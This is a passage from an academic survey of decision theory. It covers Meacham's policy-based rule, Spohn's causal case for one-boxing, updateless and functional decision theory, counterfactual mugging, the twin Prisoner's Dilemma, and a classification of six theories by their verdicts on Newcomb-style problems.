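CoEU(CS) = sum over worlds *w* of ic(*w* : CS) × iu(*w*)

where iu(*w*) is how much she initially wanted the world *w* to be actual, and ic(*w* : CS) is her initial credence in *w* on the supposition that she follows the strategy CS. In an evidential version she conditions on following it, and in a causal version she uses imaging. She should find the best strategy and do what it prescribes for the problem in front of her. Meacham describes these as the acts that she would have bound herself to perform, if she had been able to.

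The agent still uses what she has learned, because a strategy can prescribe one act if she believes it is raining and another if she doesn't. Her initial credences determine which strategy is best, and she then follows the part of it that applies given her current credences.

This rule also applies without an earlier promise or resolution, so it requires even the hitchhiker who lied to pay. Before the driver judges her, paying is the better strategy by $979,010, and the driver's mistake doesn't change that ranking.

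The causal version's recommendation still depends on when the prediction is made. Meacham imagines a predictor who makes a forecast before the player is born. No commitment she could have made would have influenced this forecast, so the causal version should recommend taking both boxes, while the evidential version should recommend taking one.

Meacham uses these rules mainly to show that a decision rule needn't lead unbound agents into disaster, and he admits that they have counterintuitive results. For example, an alcoholic enjoys the company at her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and stay sober, so under his rule she should go. This result depends on assuming that she will follow the whole strategy, although she has good evidence that she won't. Anyone who applies a policy-based theory to ordinary people has to deal with this problem.

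### Spohn's causal route to one box

Wolfgang Spohn, who had been a two-boxer since the 1970s, came to think that causal theorists could take one box without giving up their theory. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, separates an act from the decision that produces it. He uses "decision" to mean the combination of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention, and he gives the decision its own place in the causal graph.

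In the toxin puzzle, if someone decides before midnight to drink the toxin, her decision causes the scanner to detect her intention and causes her to drink the toxin the next day. Judged by its effects, deciding to drink is clearly better than deciding not to, because the prize outweighs the illness.

Spohn thinks Newcomb's problem can have the same structure. Ellery Eells had drawn a graph in which some unknown earlier factor influences both the forecast and the player's decision. On that graph she should take both boxes, since her decision has no effect on the forecast. In Spohn's graph, the decision comes before the forecast and influences it, so she should decide to take one box and then do so.

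He doesn't extend this reasoning to every correlation. In the smoking lesion problem he recommends smoking, because a gene causes both the desire to smoke and the cancer. But he describes a variant in which the desire itself causes cancer, by some route other than smoking. A rational person would then avoid having the desire, and so wouldn't smoke.

Spohn therefore evaluates a decision by its effects, using the agent's beliefs at the time she decides. If the hitchhiker decides in the desert to pay, her decision causes both the driver's trust and the later payment, so she should decide to pay.

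The difficulty is that the player in Newcomb's problem may not hear about the boxes until they are in front of her. Spohn suggests that she may have been committed to one-boxing all along, and that deliberation only reveals this to her. People often have settled beliefs about questions they have never considered, such as whether there are polar bears in Africa. He admits this may be the weak part of his account.

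Another worry is that the player may reconsider on Friday. For Spohn, someone who has truly decided refuses to reconsider. If the player can make herself refuse, her decision works like the lawyer's contract. But if she is free to reconsider, her choice on Friday comes too late to influence the forecast. Spohn has shown how CDT can recommend an early decision to take one box, but a two-boxer can accept this and still say that an undecided player should take both. In reply to Spohn, *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox* defends one-boxing in a different way, by adding non-causal knowledge to causal models.

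### A program choosing its own output

Updateless decision theory began with a post on the online forum LessWrong, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, in which Dai (2009) asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm has access to its own source code *S*, receives an input *X* containing all of its memories and sensory data, and must return an output *Y*. Running *S* doesn't settle what to return, because the question is what *S* should be.

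Dai proposes asking what would follow if *S* returned *Y* when given the input *X*. Every program that runs *S* on *X* would then receive *Y*, and any program that always gives the same answers as *S* would also return *Y* on *X*. A predictor who works out what *S* does on *X* might therefore make a different forecast if *S* returned a different output.

The theory models the physical world as another program, which runs *S* somewhere inside it. Since the agent may be unsure which program describes her world, she considers a list of candidates. She has preferences over their *execution histories*, which are complete records of what happens when they run. For each output *S* might return, a "mathematical intuition" gives the probability of each combination of histories. Dai doesn't explain how this intuition works, and treats reasoning under mathematical uncertainty as an open problem.

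McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the rule as a formula. For an input *X*, the value of an output *Y* is

EU(*Y*) = sum over *E* of M(*X*, *Y*, *E*) × U(*E*)

Here *E* is a combination of histories, one for each program, and U(*E*) is how much the agent wants *E*. M(*X*, *Y*, *E*) is the probability that *E* would occur if the algorithm returned *Y* on *X*. The agent returns the output with the highest value.

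A CDT or EDT agent would first use *X* to rule out the worlds in which she would have observed something else, but Dai's agent doesn't. She can ignore a program if what happens in it doesn't depend on what *S* returns for *X*, because the program then adds the same amount to the value of every output. If what happens does depend on it, she still counts the program, even when *X* shows that she isn't in it.

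Dai shows that an agent that chooses this way usually still makes use of its experience. In one example, an urn holds five red and five white balls, and an AI must state the probability of red before each draw, scoring higher for better predictions. Its input is the list of balls drawn so far. The best output is 5/10 for an empty list, 4/9 for a list of one red ball, and 3/8 for a list of two red balls. These are the answers it would get by updating its beliefs. It never updates them, but the best output for each input already takes account of what that input shows.

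For the hitchhiker, the input is that she is safe in the city, and the output is either paying or not paying. The driver's judgement in the desert depends on which output she would give, so she should pay under UDT. She knows by then that she has survived, but the histories in which the driver leaves her to die still count when UDT is used to choose between the outputs.

### Why the agent must compare whole policies

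Dai soon noticed that an agent who evaluates one output at a time, as in this first version, may fail to coordinate with what she would do on a different input. Dai corrected this in a 2010 follow-up post, *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy*.

Suppose someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers her a choice between $10 and $20. He also simulates what she would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way. If the two choices differ, she gets nothing. Taking $20 whichever way the coin lands is obviously best.

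But suppose the coin lands heads, and the agent thinks it 70% likely that she would take $10 on tails, whatever she chooses now. In the heads world, taking $10 has an expected value of 0.7 × $10 = $7, and taking $20 has an expected value of 0.3 × $20 = $6. The same calculation applies to the tails world, where she would be paid on the same terms, so she chooses $10. If she reasons the same way on tails, she chooses $10 there too, which confirms the belief that led her to choose it.

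The corrected version, UDT1.1, compares policies. As McAllister sets it out, the agent

1. lists every mapping *f* from inputs to outputs that she might be implementing;
2. computes EU(*f*) = sum over *E* of M(*f*, *E*) × U(*E*) for each, where M(*f*, *E*) is the probability of the histories *E* if she implements *f*;
3. picks the mapping *f*\* with the highest value;
4. returns *f*\*(*X*) when she receives the input *X*.

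The coin case has four mappings. Taking $20 on both inputs is worth $20, taking $10 on both is worth $10, and the two mixed mappings are worth nothing. She picks the first, so she takes $20 whichever side she sees.

The first three steps don't use the actual input, so she could carry them out once and remember the result. In practice, the list of mappings would be far too long. Two possible outputs and twenty possible inputs already give 2²⁰ mappings, more than a million. UDT1.1 defines the best policy, but a working agent would need a way to find it without listing every mapping.

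### Paying after losing the toss

Vladimir Nesov's *counterfactual mugging* best shows what is unusual about UDT. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid on tails. He now tells her all this and that the coin has landed tails, and asks for the $100.

Assume that he is always right. Before the toss, the two policies have these values:

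- Pay on tails: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.
- Refuse on tails: $0.

Under UDT, she should therefore pay, even though she knows that she has lost the toss, that she will never see the $10,000, and that nobody will reward her later for paying. Under both CDT and EDT, she should refuse, because paying would neither cause anything good nor be evidence of anything good.

The policy can be worthwhile even if the predictor is much less reliable than this. Let *g* be the amount by which being disposed to pay raises the chance that he predicts payment. The policy then has an expected gain of 0.5 × *g* × $10,000 and an expected cost of 0.5 × $100, so it is worthwhile whenever *g* is more than 0.01.

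As with the transparent boxes, CDT and EDT agents would both have wanted to bind themselves, though by different deadlines. A CDT agent would want to sign a contract to pay on tails, but only before the predictor examined her. An EDT agent would want to sign it at any time before she learned how the coin had landed, provided she regarded signing as evidence that he had predicted she would pay.

Counterfactual mugging also divides the theories that agree about the hitchhiker. By the time the hitchhiker reaches the city, her policy of paying has saved her life, whereas the person who has lost the toss has got nothing from hers but a request for $100. By Gauthier's test, she shouldn't keep a promise to pay, since keeping it would leave her worse off than if she had made no promise. Paying could pass the test only as part of a wider policy that had already gained her more than $100, or that she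 still expected to. McClennen's requirement that the plan be defensible at the time of choice seems to exclude paying for the same reason. Under Meacham's rule, she should pay as long as her initial credences don't settle the outcome of the toss.

An agent might also reach UDT's answer by an ordinary causal calculation, if she thinks she could be the predictor's simulation. Suppose the predictor runs a perfect copy of her only if the coin lands heads, and shows the copy tails. When asked for the money, she might then think she is equally likely to be the person or the copy. If she is the copy and cares about the person, paying causes the person to receive $10,000. The expected gain is again 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. But if the predictor instead studies her character without creating anybody who might be her, she should keep the $100 according to CDT.

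### Making causal decision theory updateless

UDT differs from CDT in several respects at once, so it isn't obvious which of them makes the agent leave the $1,000 when both boxes are transparent. The causal graphs of MacDermott and colleagues make it possible to separate them. An updateless version of CDT would choose the decision rule *r* that maximises

E[V | do(RULE = *r*)]

where a decision rule is a policy for this one choice. There are two changes from CDT's usual formula. The agent intervenes on her rule instead of her act, and she leaves out what she has observed.

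When she sees two full boxes, either change alone still favors taking both. If she intervenes on her rule but still conditions on what she sees, the million is there under either rule, so a rule of taking both boxes is better by $1,000. If she ignores what she sees but intervenes only on her act, the forecast stays the same, so taking both is again better by $1,000.

With both changes, her rule influences the forecast and she no longer treats the forecast as known. A rule of one-boxing when she sees the million is worth $990,010 and a rule of two-boxing is worth $11,000, so she leaves the $1,000. As MacDermott and colleagues point out, this requires only the ordinary physical notion of causation. Someone can accept all of CDT's claims about what causes what and still one-box with transparent boxes if she chooses policies from her prior beliefs.

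This updateless causal theory differs from UDT. If a predictor examined the player's parents and made a forecast before she was born, her rule could not have influenced it, so an updateless causal theorist would take both boxes. UDT's recommendation depends on whether the forecast would be different if her program had a different output, not on the order of events in itself. The two theories differ for the same reason when an agent plays against her own copy.

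### Which beliefs count as prior

A theory that evaluates policies from prior beliefs has to specify the prior, and the answer can depend heavily on which one it is. Suppose that the coin in counterfactual mugging lands tails with probability *t*. The policy of paying is then worth

(1 − *t*) × $10,000 − *t* × $100

With a fair coin this is $4,950. It falls to $1 if *t* is 0.99 and to −$49.50 if *t* is 0.995. Two people might therefore watch the same coin land tails, agree about everything that has happened and will happen, and still differ over whether to pay because they once disagreed about the coin's bias. For a CDT or EDT agent, the bias no longer matters once the coin has landed.

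The value of a policy also depends on how much the agent includes in her prior. In a version where a distant digit of pi replaces the coin, the predictor asks for $100 if the digit is odd. An agent who has never calculated the digit may give odd and even a probability of one half each, which makes the policy of paying worth $4,950. If her prior includes the fact that the digit is odd, the same policy is worth −$100. The coin toss separated "before" from "after", but no event does so here because the digit was always fixed. An updateless agent must therefore decide which mathematical facts to treat as unknown when she evaluates her policies, including some that she has since worked out.

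Meacham notices a related effect with transparent boxes. If the player's initial credences already specify what the boxes contain, the evidential version of his rule recommends taking both, because she has never expected one-boxing to make her rich.

A prior based on very little information has problems of its own. An agent with such a prior might consider, besides the man with the coin, a benefactor who gives $10,000 to anyone he predicts would refuse to pay that man. If she initially thinks she will meet the man with the coin with probability *m* and the benefactor with probability *n*, the policy of paying is worth $4,950 × *m* − $10,000 × *n*. She should therefore refuse if the benefactor is at least half as likely as the man with the coin. A CDT or EDT agent who meets the man with the coin can ignore the benefactor, but an updateless agent still assigns the benefactor his original probability.

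The benefactor resembles the demon in Schwarz's *Newcomb's Revenge*, and one can again reply that such characters are rare. But people have learned this from experience with one another, so the reply works only if the agent's prior already includes a good deal of experience. The more it includes, the more bargains she will refuse to honour because she already knows their outcome.

Meacham considers three candidates for the prior. The first is the agent's earliest actual credences, but he thinks giving these such authority would be arbitrary. He prefers the second, her "ur-priors", which are the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence. If rationality fixes a single set of ur-priors, everyone shares them, and otherwise they vary from person to person. The third is the initial credences of an ideal person in her situation. He also describes a version in which the agent uses her current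 beliefs to estimate what her initial credences might have been.

Some people object to Meacham that an agent should do what seems reasonable by her present credences, not her initial ones. He replies that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by her present credences, the objectors are assuming that the standard theory is correct. If it means following his rule, an agent who follows the rule is already doing what is reasonable. He justifies the rule on the grounds that it gives the right answers. This is a fair reply, but it leaves the rule only as secure as those answers. The rule's answer looks right in the hitchhiker case, where most people already think she should pay. Counterfactual mugging supports the rule much less, because many people think that the person who has lost the toss should keep her $100.

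For a computer program, a more natural choice of prior is its creator's beliefs when she wrote the code. A comment below Dai's post suggests that a program should return whatever its creator would have put in a giant table of best outputs, given enough time and computing power. She would have wanted it to pay on losing the toss, because paying was the better policy when she wrote the code. Nobody writes a person's code, so the hitchhiker can't use this approach to choose among her own past beliefs.

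The prior in UDT can also be read as a measure of how much the agent cares about each possible world. In Dai's formulation, she has preferences about how a whole collection of programs should run. If she cares about each program independently, her preferences can take the form of a probability for each program and a utility for each history. If these probabilities measure how much she cares, then when she learns that the coin landed tails, she finds out which world she is in but doesn't care less about the world where it landed heads. It therefore makes sense for her to pay $100 in the tails world to secure $10,000 in the heads world.

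Dai makes this less strange by taking seriously Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. If the hypothesis is true, somebody may really get the $10,000. Dai suggests treating it as the default setting for a decision theory, since nobody can rule it out, and adds that people might in any case care directly about mathematical structures.

Most people's preferences don't seem to be like this. They care especially about what happens to themselves in their actual situation, a kind of preference philosophers call *indexical*. Someone who wants money for the person she now knows herself to be gets nothing from a payment to a version of her who won the toss. Some people who work on UDT therefore grant that objections to paying have some force for humans. If so, the disagreement about counterfactual mugging is partly about what the agent wants.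 An agent who gives every possible version of herself its prior weight should pay, while one who cares only about the version that lost needs some further reason to do what she would have agreed to before the toss.

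## Functional decision theory

An agent who follows UDT asks what would happen if her decision algorithm gave a different output. An agent who follows functional decision theory (FDT) asks the same question but answers it by intervening on a graph, as causal decision theorists do. She sets the output of her decision procedure in the graph, works out what would change as a result, and chooses the output with the best expected outcome.

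FDT grew out of the same online discussions as UDT. Yudkowsky was talking about an earlier version, timeless decision theory, well before he released a full account in 2010. Dai says at the start of *Towards a New Decision Theory* that he wrote it partly because he saw little hope of Yudkowsky publishing soon. Soares and Fallenstein later proposed building on two recent insights, policy selection and reasoning about what would follow if a fixed computation had a different result. Yudkowsky and Soares combined them in the fullest statement of FDT. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017) describes FDT as a generalisation of UDT and a successor to timeless decision theory. Levinstein and Soares (2020) published a later version in *The Journal of Philosophy* under the same title.

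### Two calculators and one sum

Yudkowsky imagines a calculator in Mongolia and another on Neptune, both about to multiply 678 by 987. Suppose someone knows that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168 and thinks the two equally likely. She might happily pay $1 for a bet that wins $10 if the Mongolian calculator shows 669,186, and another $1 for a bet that wins $10 if the one on Neptune shows 669,168. But she shouldn't pay even 10 cents for a bet that wins $100 if both happen. That bet would be worth $25 if the displays were independent.

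A common cause, such as the factory that made both machines, doesn't fully explain the match. Suppose she has inspected both calculators and knows their complete physical state. Knowing about the factory then adds nothing, and in an ordinary causal graph the two displays should now be independent. If they were dice, the roll of one would tell her nothing more about the other after such an inspection. Yet until she does the multiplication, she still expects the calculators' displays to match.

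Yudkowsky solves this by adding a node for the result of the abstract calculation, with arrows from it to both displays. The node represents her ignorance of what follows from things she already believes, not a physical object that acts on the displays. In the graph, this ignorance behaves much as ignorance of a physical cause would.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation behind those arrows *subjunctive dependence*. When two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour subjunctively depends on that function. In their example, two calculators add 6288 and 1048. If one shows 7336, the other will almost certainly show the same, though a cosmic ray striking a circuit could make them differ. The calculators needn't share a history. If humans and aliens had discovered arithmetic independently on opposite sides of the universe, their calculators would still agree.

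Yudkowsky and Soares treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. A scribe in Paris who copies down a calculator's answer would have written something else if the answer had been different, so what she writes depends on the calculation both causally and subjunctively. Correlation alone is not enough for subjunctive dependence. If her calculator and one in Tokyo both happened to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

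A decision procedure is also a function, since it takes an agent's beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. A predictor with an accurate model of that procedure computes the same function, as the second calculator does. A lesion computes nothing about how the agent will decide. Under FDT, the agent should therefore take account of the connection between her decision and the prediction, and ignore the connection between her decision and the lesion.

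### The rule

A CDT agent chooses the act *a* that maximises E[V | do(ACT = *a*), OBS = *x*]. An FDT agent with the same observations *x* chooses

argmax over *a* of E[V | do(FDT(P, G, *x*) = *a*)]

where "argmax over *a*" means the act for which the expected value is highest. P is her credences and G is her graph, which has arrows for subjunctive dependence as well as for ordinary causation. FDT(P, G, *x*) is a variable in her model that stands for the output of FDT when it runs on exactly these inputs.

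An agent's model can include a variable for the result of using that very model without being circular, because she can name the result before she knows what it is, just as she can write "the answer to this sum" before doing the sum. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a theorem that Stephen Kleene proved in 1938, which shows how to construct data structures that accurately represent themselves.

The rule differs from CDT's in two ways. The first is the variable that the agent sets. A CDT agent imagines her act changing while everything upstream of it stays the same. An FDT agent imagines her decision procedure returning a different output, which changes everything that depends on that output, including her act and any accurate forecast of it. Soares and Levinstein's slogan is "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action", though they add that FDT is still a theory of which act to perform, not which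 algorithm to have.

The second difference is how the agents use what they observe. A CDT agent conditions on what she has seen, so she gives no further weight to situations in which she would have seen something else. An FDT agent still gives weight to those situations, and uses what she has seen to pick out which variable to set. If she sees a full box, she sets the output for the input "full", and if she sees an empty one, she sets the output for "empty".

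The rule sets the output for one observation at a time, as the first version of UDT did. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version where the agent chooses a whole policy, but they think this matters only in some problems with several agents. The coin with the $10 and $20 prizes seems to be such a problem, because the agent has to coordinate with a simulation of herself.

FDT agrees with both CDT and EDT when everything correlated with an agent's act is correlated with it only because the act causes it. In other cases, FDT's answer depends on where the arrows of subjunctive dependence go. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no general method for finding these arrows, and supposing that a fixed function has a different output is a *counterpossible*, a supposition that is logically impossible. In their examples, they put the arrows where it seems natural.

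### Playing against a twin

Suppose an agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against her psychological twin. They sit in separate rooms and can't communicate, but they know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. The agent's payoffs are as follows, and her twin's are the mirror image:

| | Her twin cooperates | Her twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
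| She defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The twin prisoner's dilemma has the same four payoffs as Newcomb's problem, and David Lewis argued in 1979 that it is a Newcomb problem. Each player receives a million dollars if and only if her twin cooperates, and an extra thousand if and only if she herself defects. Defecting therefore corresponds to taking the visible $1,000, and the twin's cooperation corresponds to the million being in the closed box. The twin thinks like the agent, which is enough to make their choices match without any forecast.

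A CDT agent defects for the same reason she takes both boxes. Her twin also defects, and they get $1,000 each. In the FDT agent's graph, arrows run from the output of the shared procedure to both players' acts. If she sets the output to "cooperate", both players cooperate and she gets $1,000,000. If she sets it to "defect", both defect and she gets $1,000. So she cooperates.

Real partners are never this similar, but FDT can recommend cooperation with much less similarity. Let *s* be the agent's credence that the other player runs her procedure on the same inputs, and suppose that otherwise the other player's choice has nothing to do with hers. Cooperating gains her an expected *s* × $1,000,000 through the shared procedure and costs her the extra $1,000, so under FDT she should cooperate whenever *s* is above 0.1%.

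The threshold is much higher for the two prisoners who face up to eight years in jail. Silence shortens a prisoner's sentence by four years if her partner is running the same procedure. If he isn't, it adds three years when he confesses and one year when he doesn't. Under FDT, she should stay silent only if *s* is above 43%, assuming a partner running a different procedure would confess, or above 20%, assuming he wouldn't.

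Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to less exotic cases. Suppose ten agents can each pay $1,000 to vote, and each will receive $1,000,000 if and only if all ten vote. FDT agents who know that they all reason alike will vote, since each nets $999,000 if they all vote and nothing if none do. Yudkowsky and Soares say that CDT agents won't vote unless they already expect the other nine to. This is a weaker argument for FDT than the twin case, because not voting doesn't dominate voting. A CDT agent should vote if she thinks there is more than a 0.1% chance that the other nine all will, which is the case if she thinks each of them is independently 47% likely to vote.

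In another of their examples, an agent values getting fit at $1,000,000 and would pay $1,000 to skip any one visit to the gym. She needs a few dozen visits, say 36, so the whole plan is worth $964,000. A CDT agent stays home because she doesn't think today's visit will make her go next week. An FDT agent reasons that she faces the same decision every week and will presumably keep reaching the same conclusion, so she goes.

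But it isn't quite the same decision. By the tenth week she remembers nine visits and may be tired of them, so her procedure receives a different input, and two calculators given different sums needn't show the same number. To reach the answer Yudkowsky and Soares want, she needs a reason to think the outputs are linked even though the inputs differ. Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that nobody has a full theory of when two algorithms are similar enough for this. Computer programs are easy to copy exactly, which is one reason writers on FDT often have artificial agents in mind.

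### A twin in the predictor's head

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor needn't run the player's decision procedure in the way a twin does. But if she has an accurate model of the player's reasoning, Yudkowsky and Soares say, the player in effect has a twin inside the predictor's mind. In the player's graph, one arrow goes from the output of her procedure to her act and another goes to the forecast, which determines what is in the closed box. She evaluates the two outputs like this:

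- Output "one box": she takes one box and the closed box is full with probability 0.99, so she expects $990,000.
- Output "both boxes": she takes both and the closed box is full with probability 0.01, so she expects $11,000.

An FDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem. She calculates the same expected utilities as EDT does, but she doesn't condition on her act. An evidentialist who is certain that she will take both boxes can't evaluate taking one. An FDT agent can, because she can set a variable to any value, even when she is sure it has another. Her answer therefore doesn't depend on what she already expects to do.

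She does not need to buy a contract from the lawyer, because she would take one box anyway, even if she first heard of the game on Friday, long after the scan. Soares and Levinstein stress that subjunctive dependence does not depend on timing, so it would hold even if the predictor had made the forecast before the player was born.

FDT's recommendation depends on how the predictor makes the forecast. Suppose she ignores the player's reasoning and only checks for a gene that happens to be common among one-boxers. Even if this method is right 99% of the time, the forecast doesn't depend on the output of the player's decision procedure. FDT then recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does, while EDT still recommends taking one if the player's act remains evidence about the gene.

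A player who doesn't know which method the predictor uses can weigh the two possibilities. Yudkowsky's graphs for timeless decision theory allow for this with an extra variable that determines which computation the predictor runs. If *m* is the player's credence that the predictor models her reasoning with 99% accuracy rather than relying on the gene, then with the usual prizes one-boxing gains *m* × $980,000 and costs $1,000. She should therefore take one box if *m* is more than about 0.1%.

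### When she is nearly sure that the box is full

An FDT agent knows how FDT agents choose, so she should be almost certain that she will take one box, and about 99% confident that the million is there. Why doesn't she change her mind and take both, as a CDT agent with the same credence would?

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the agent's 99% confidence rests on her belief that her procedure outputs "one box". To evaluate taking both, she has to suppose that the procedure outputs "both boxes" on these same inputs. If it did, an accurate model of it would have given the same output, and the box would probably be empty. They compare this to asking what elliptic curves would be like if Fermat's last theorem were false. A mathematician who is certain the theorem is true wouldn't expect to change that one fact and leave the rest of mathematics unchanged.

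The FDT agent can reason this way while accepting that her choice has no causal effect on the earlier forecast. She can also agree with the two-boxer that if her procedure output "one box" and a muscle spasm made her grab both, she would very probably leave with $1,001,000. The two-boxer thinks this is the supposition that matters, since it changes her act and nothing earlier. The FDT agent thinks it is the wrong thing to suppose when deciding, because she is choosing the output of her procedure rather than the movement of her hand.

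Yudkowsky grants that an experiment couldn't strictly show which of them is right, since people only observe the results of the choices they actually make. But he suggests trying the other option once, out of curiosity, as an informal test. A two-boxer who expects the closed box to be empty thinks that taking it alone would get her nothing. If she tries it, the predictor will have foreseen the experiment, and she will find a million dollars in the box.

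Yudkowsky also has the causal theorist reply that the proper test is for some outside force, unknown to the predictor, to press the button for her. MacDermott and colleagues describe a similar procedure for finding the probabilities that CDT uses. An experimenter gathers agents similar to the player and assigns them acts at random, in a way that the predictor can't foresee. The agents assigned both boxes would do $1,000 better on average than those assigned one.

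Both tests would turn out as their proponents predict. An experimenter can find out what happens when people choose differently and what happens when someone overrides their choice, but cannot learn from either result which of these a player should imagine while deciding.

### Seeing the million and leaving the thousand

The second difference from CDT matters when the boxes are transparent. The player's procedure has one output for the input "full" and another for the input "empty", and her graph has a separate variable for each. The predictor's forecast depends on the output for "full". The forecast determines what the player sees, and what she sees determines which output controls her act.

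Suppose she sees that both boxes are full. She first sets her output for "full" to "leave the $1,000" and follows the arrows. With probability 0.99, the predictor forecasts this and she gets the million. With probability 0.01, the predictor misjudges her, so she finds the second box empty and acts on her output for "empty" instead. If that output is to take the $1,000, her expected total is again $990,010. When she sets the output for "full" to "take both", she imagines that she would probably be looking at an empty box right now, and her expected total is only $11,000. She therefore leaves the $1,000.

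These totals assume that she would take the $1,000 if she found the second box empty, but being unsure of this makes little difference. Leaving the $1,000 is worth between $990,000 and $990,010, and taking both is worth between $10,010 and $11,000, depending on how likely she thinks she would be to take the $1,000 if the second box were empty.

Yudkowsky and Soares have her reason that her current thoughts are the procedure she runs on seeing a full box, and that the predictor has modelled this procedure. She therefore doesn't assume that it is controlling her body, even though she can see that the box is full. If it outputs "take both", it will usually not control her body, because she will usually see an empty box instead. The same reasoning leads FDT agents to pay the driver in the hitchhiker problem after arriving safely in the city, and to refuse certain blackmailers who have already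 carried out their side of the threat.

If the predictor simply forecast which boxes the player would take, a player could make every forecast wrong by following the rule "take one box if and only if the million is missing". She would take both boxes if the predictor forecast one and filled the second, and one box if it forecast two and left the second empty. The predictor therefore couldn't be reliable.

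MacDermott and colleagues avoid this inconsistency by making accurate forecasts depend on the player's decision rule rather than her decision. The predictor can reliably work out what she would do on seeing the million, even if she never sees it. Meacham instead forbade such contrary policies. Both solutions make the problem consistent, but only Meacham's restricts what the player can choose.

### Smoking with a lesion that changes desires

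In the smoking lesion problem, FDT recommends the same action as CDT. The calculation takes some care because the lesion makes people want to smoke, and an agent's desires are among the inputs to her decision procedure.

The inputs to FDT determine its output, so a lesion cannot change the output for given inputs, just as it cannot change the sum of 6288 and 1048. It would therefore be a mistake to draw an arrow from the lesion to that output. Soares and Levinstein make this point about a related brain lesion case. The lesion can still affect which inputs the agent has, and hence which function she is running.

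In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, where the agent doesn't know her own tastes, smoking is worth $1,000 to her if she has the lesion and −$1 if she doesn't.

Suppose she does in fact have the taste for smoking. She sets the output of the procedure that goes with this taste. This can't alter whether she has the lesion, so her credence *p* that she has it stays the same. Let *q* be her credence that she would smoke if she had the other set of preferences. The chance of surviving is 1% with the lesion and 99% without it, which gives

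- smoke: *p* × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − *p*) × ($990,000 + *q* × $1,000)
- refrain: *p* × $10,000 + (1 − *p*) × ($990,000 + *q* × $1,000).

Smoking is better by *p* × $1,000. If *p* is 0.2 and *q* is 0, the totals are $794,200 for smoking and $794,000 for not smoking. In CDT's calculation, smoking was better by the full $1,000. The margin is smaller here because the output she is setting controls her act only if she has the lesion. If she doesn't, the other procedure decides what she does.

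An FDT agent without the lesion slightly dislikes smoking and refrains. In a population of FDT agents, everyone with the lesion would therefore smoke and nobody else would, so smoking would be a certain sign of the lesion. Agents with the lesion would smoke despite this.

Yudkowsky and Soares also use a missing arrow to explain why an FDT agent refuses the blackmailer who writes about termites. The agent's response affects whether the letter comes, but not whether her house has termites.

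### Six theories and three problems

FDT changes both what the agent sets and how she uses her observations, so we can't tell from its results alone which change produced them. MacDermott and colleagues separate the two changes by classifying decision theories in two ways.

One is how the agent supposes that she chooses something. An evidential theory has her condition on it, a causal theory has her intervene in a graph of physical causes, and a functional theory has her intervene in a graph that also includes logical dependence. The other is how she treats what she has observed. An *updateful* theory has her choose an act given her observations. An *updateless* theory has her choose a decision rule without conditioning on them. This gives six theories, of which ordinary EDT and CDT are updateful and FDT is updateless:

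| | Evidential | Causal | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful | EDT: condition on the act and the observations | CDT: set the act in a physical graph, given the observations | Updateful FDT: set the act in a logical graph, given the observations |
| Updateless | Updateless EDT: condition on the rule | Updateless CDT: set the rule in a physical graph | FDT: set the rule in a logical graph |

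This version of FDT is slightly simplified, since the agent sets her whole rule instead of its output for a single observation. MacDermott and colleagues know of no earlier description of updateful FDT, though they see a resemblance to Spohn's theory. They give these verdicts:

| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
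| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

With transparent boxes, all three updateful theories recommend taking both and all three updateless theories recommend taking only one, whether the agent conditions, intervenes physically or intervenes logically. An FDT agent therefore leaves the $1,000 she can see because she is updateless, not because of subjunctive dependence.

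Against a twin, by contrast, both causal theories recommend defecting and the other four recommend cooperating, so being updateless makes no difference. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the same is true of the twin version of any game where each player makes a single choice without first observing anything, since there is nothing to update on.

Updateless CDT recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem but defecting against a twin, even if the twin case is a Newcomb problem, because it considers only physical influence. The predictor examines the player, so the player's policy physically influences the forecast. For the twin case, MacDermott and colleagues imagine two agents whose identical source code compiles into identical policies. The code is a common cause of both policies, and neither policy influences the other. If "changing my policy" means physically changing the compiled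 code in one machine, the other machine is unaffected. If it means changing how the source code compiles wherever it runs, both policies change together. An updateless causal theorist uses the first meaning and defects, while an FDT agent uses the second and cooperates.

The answer to Newcomb's problem depends on that influence. If the predictor made the forecast before the player was born, an updateless causal theorist would take both boxes, and Lewis's parallel would hold for her too. In MacDermott and colleagues' version of the problem, however, only ordinary CDT leads the player to take both boxes, so changing either feature would make her take one.

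Updateless EDT agrees with FDT on all three problems, and it doesn't need a graph of logical dependence. An agent can follow it if she knows how well people with different decision rules tend to do. MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. It also avoids two of the problem cases raised against ordinary EDT. A policy of paying the termite blackmailer loses $990 more on average than a policy of refusing, so an updateless evidentialist refuses. A cosmic ray that makes an agent's hand do the wrong thing doesn't change her rule, so having a rule of taking the $100 is no evidence that a ray has hit her.

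To show that subjunctive dependence is also needed, a defender of FDT must find a case in which the agent's rule is evidence of something bad that doesn't depend on the rule. MacDermott and colleagues give the smoking lesion as their example of a problem on which the two theories seem to disagree, but Yudkowsky and Soares want philosophers to abandon that problem.

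## Whether getting richer shows a choice to be rational

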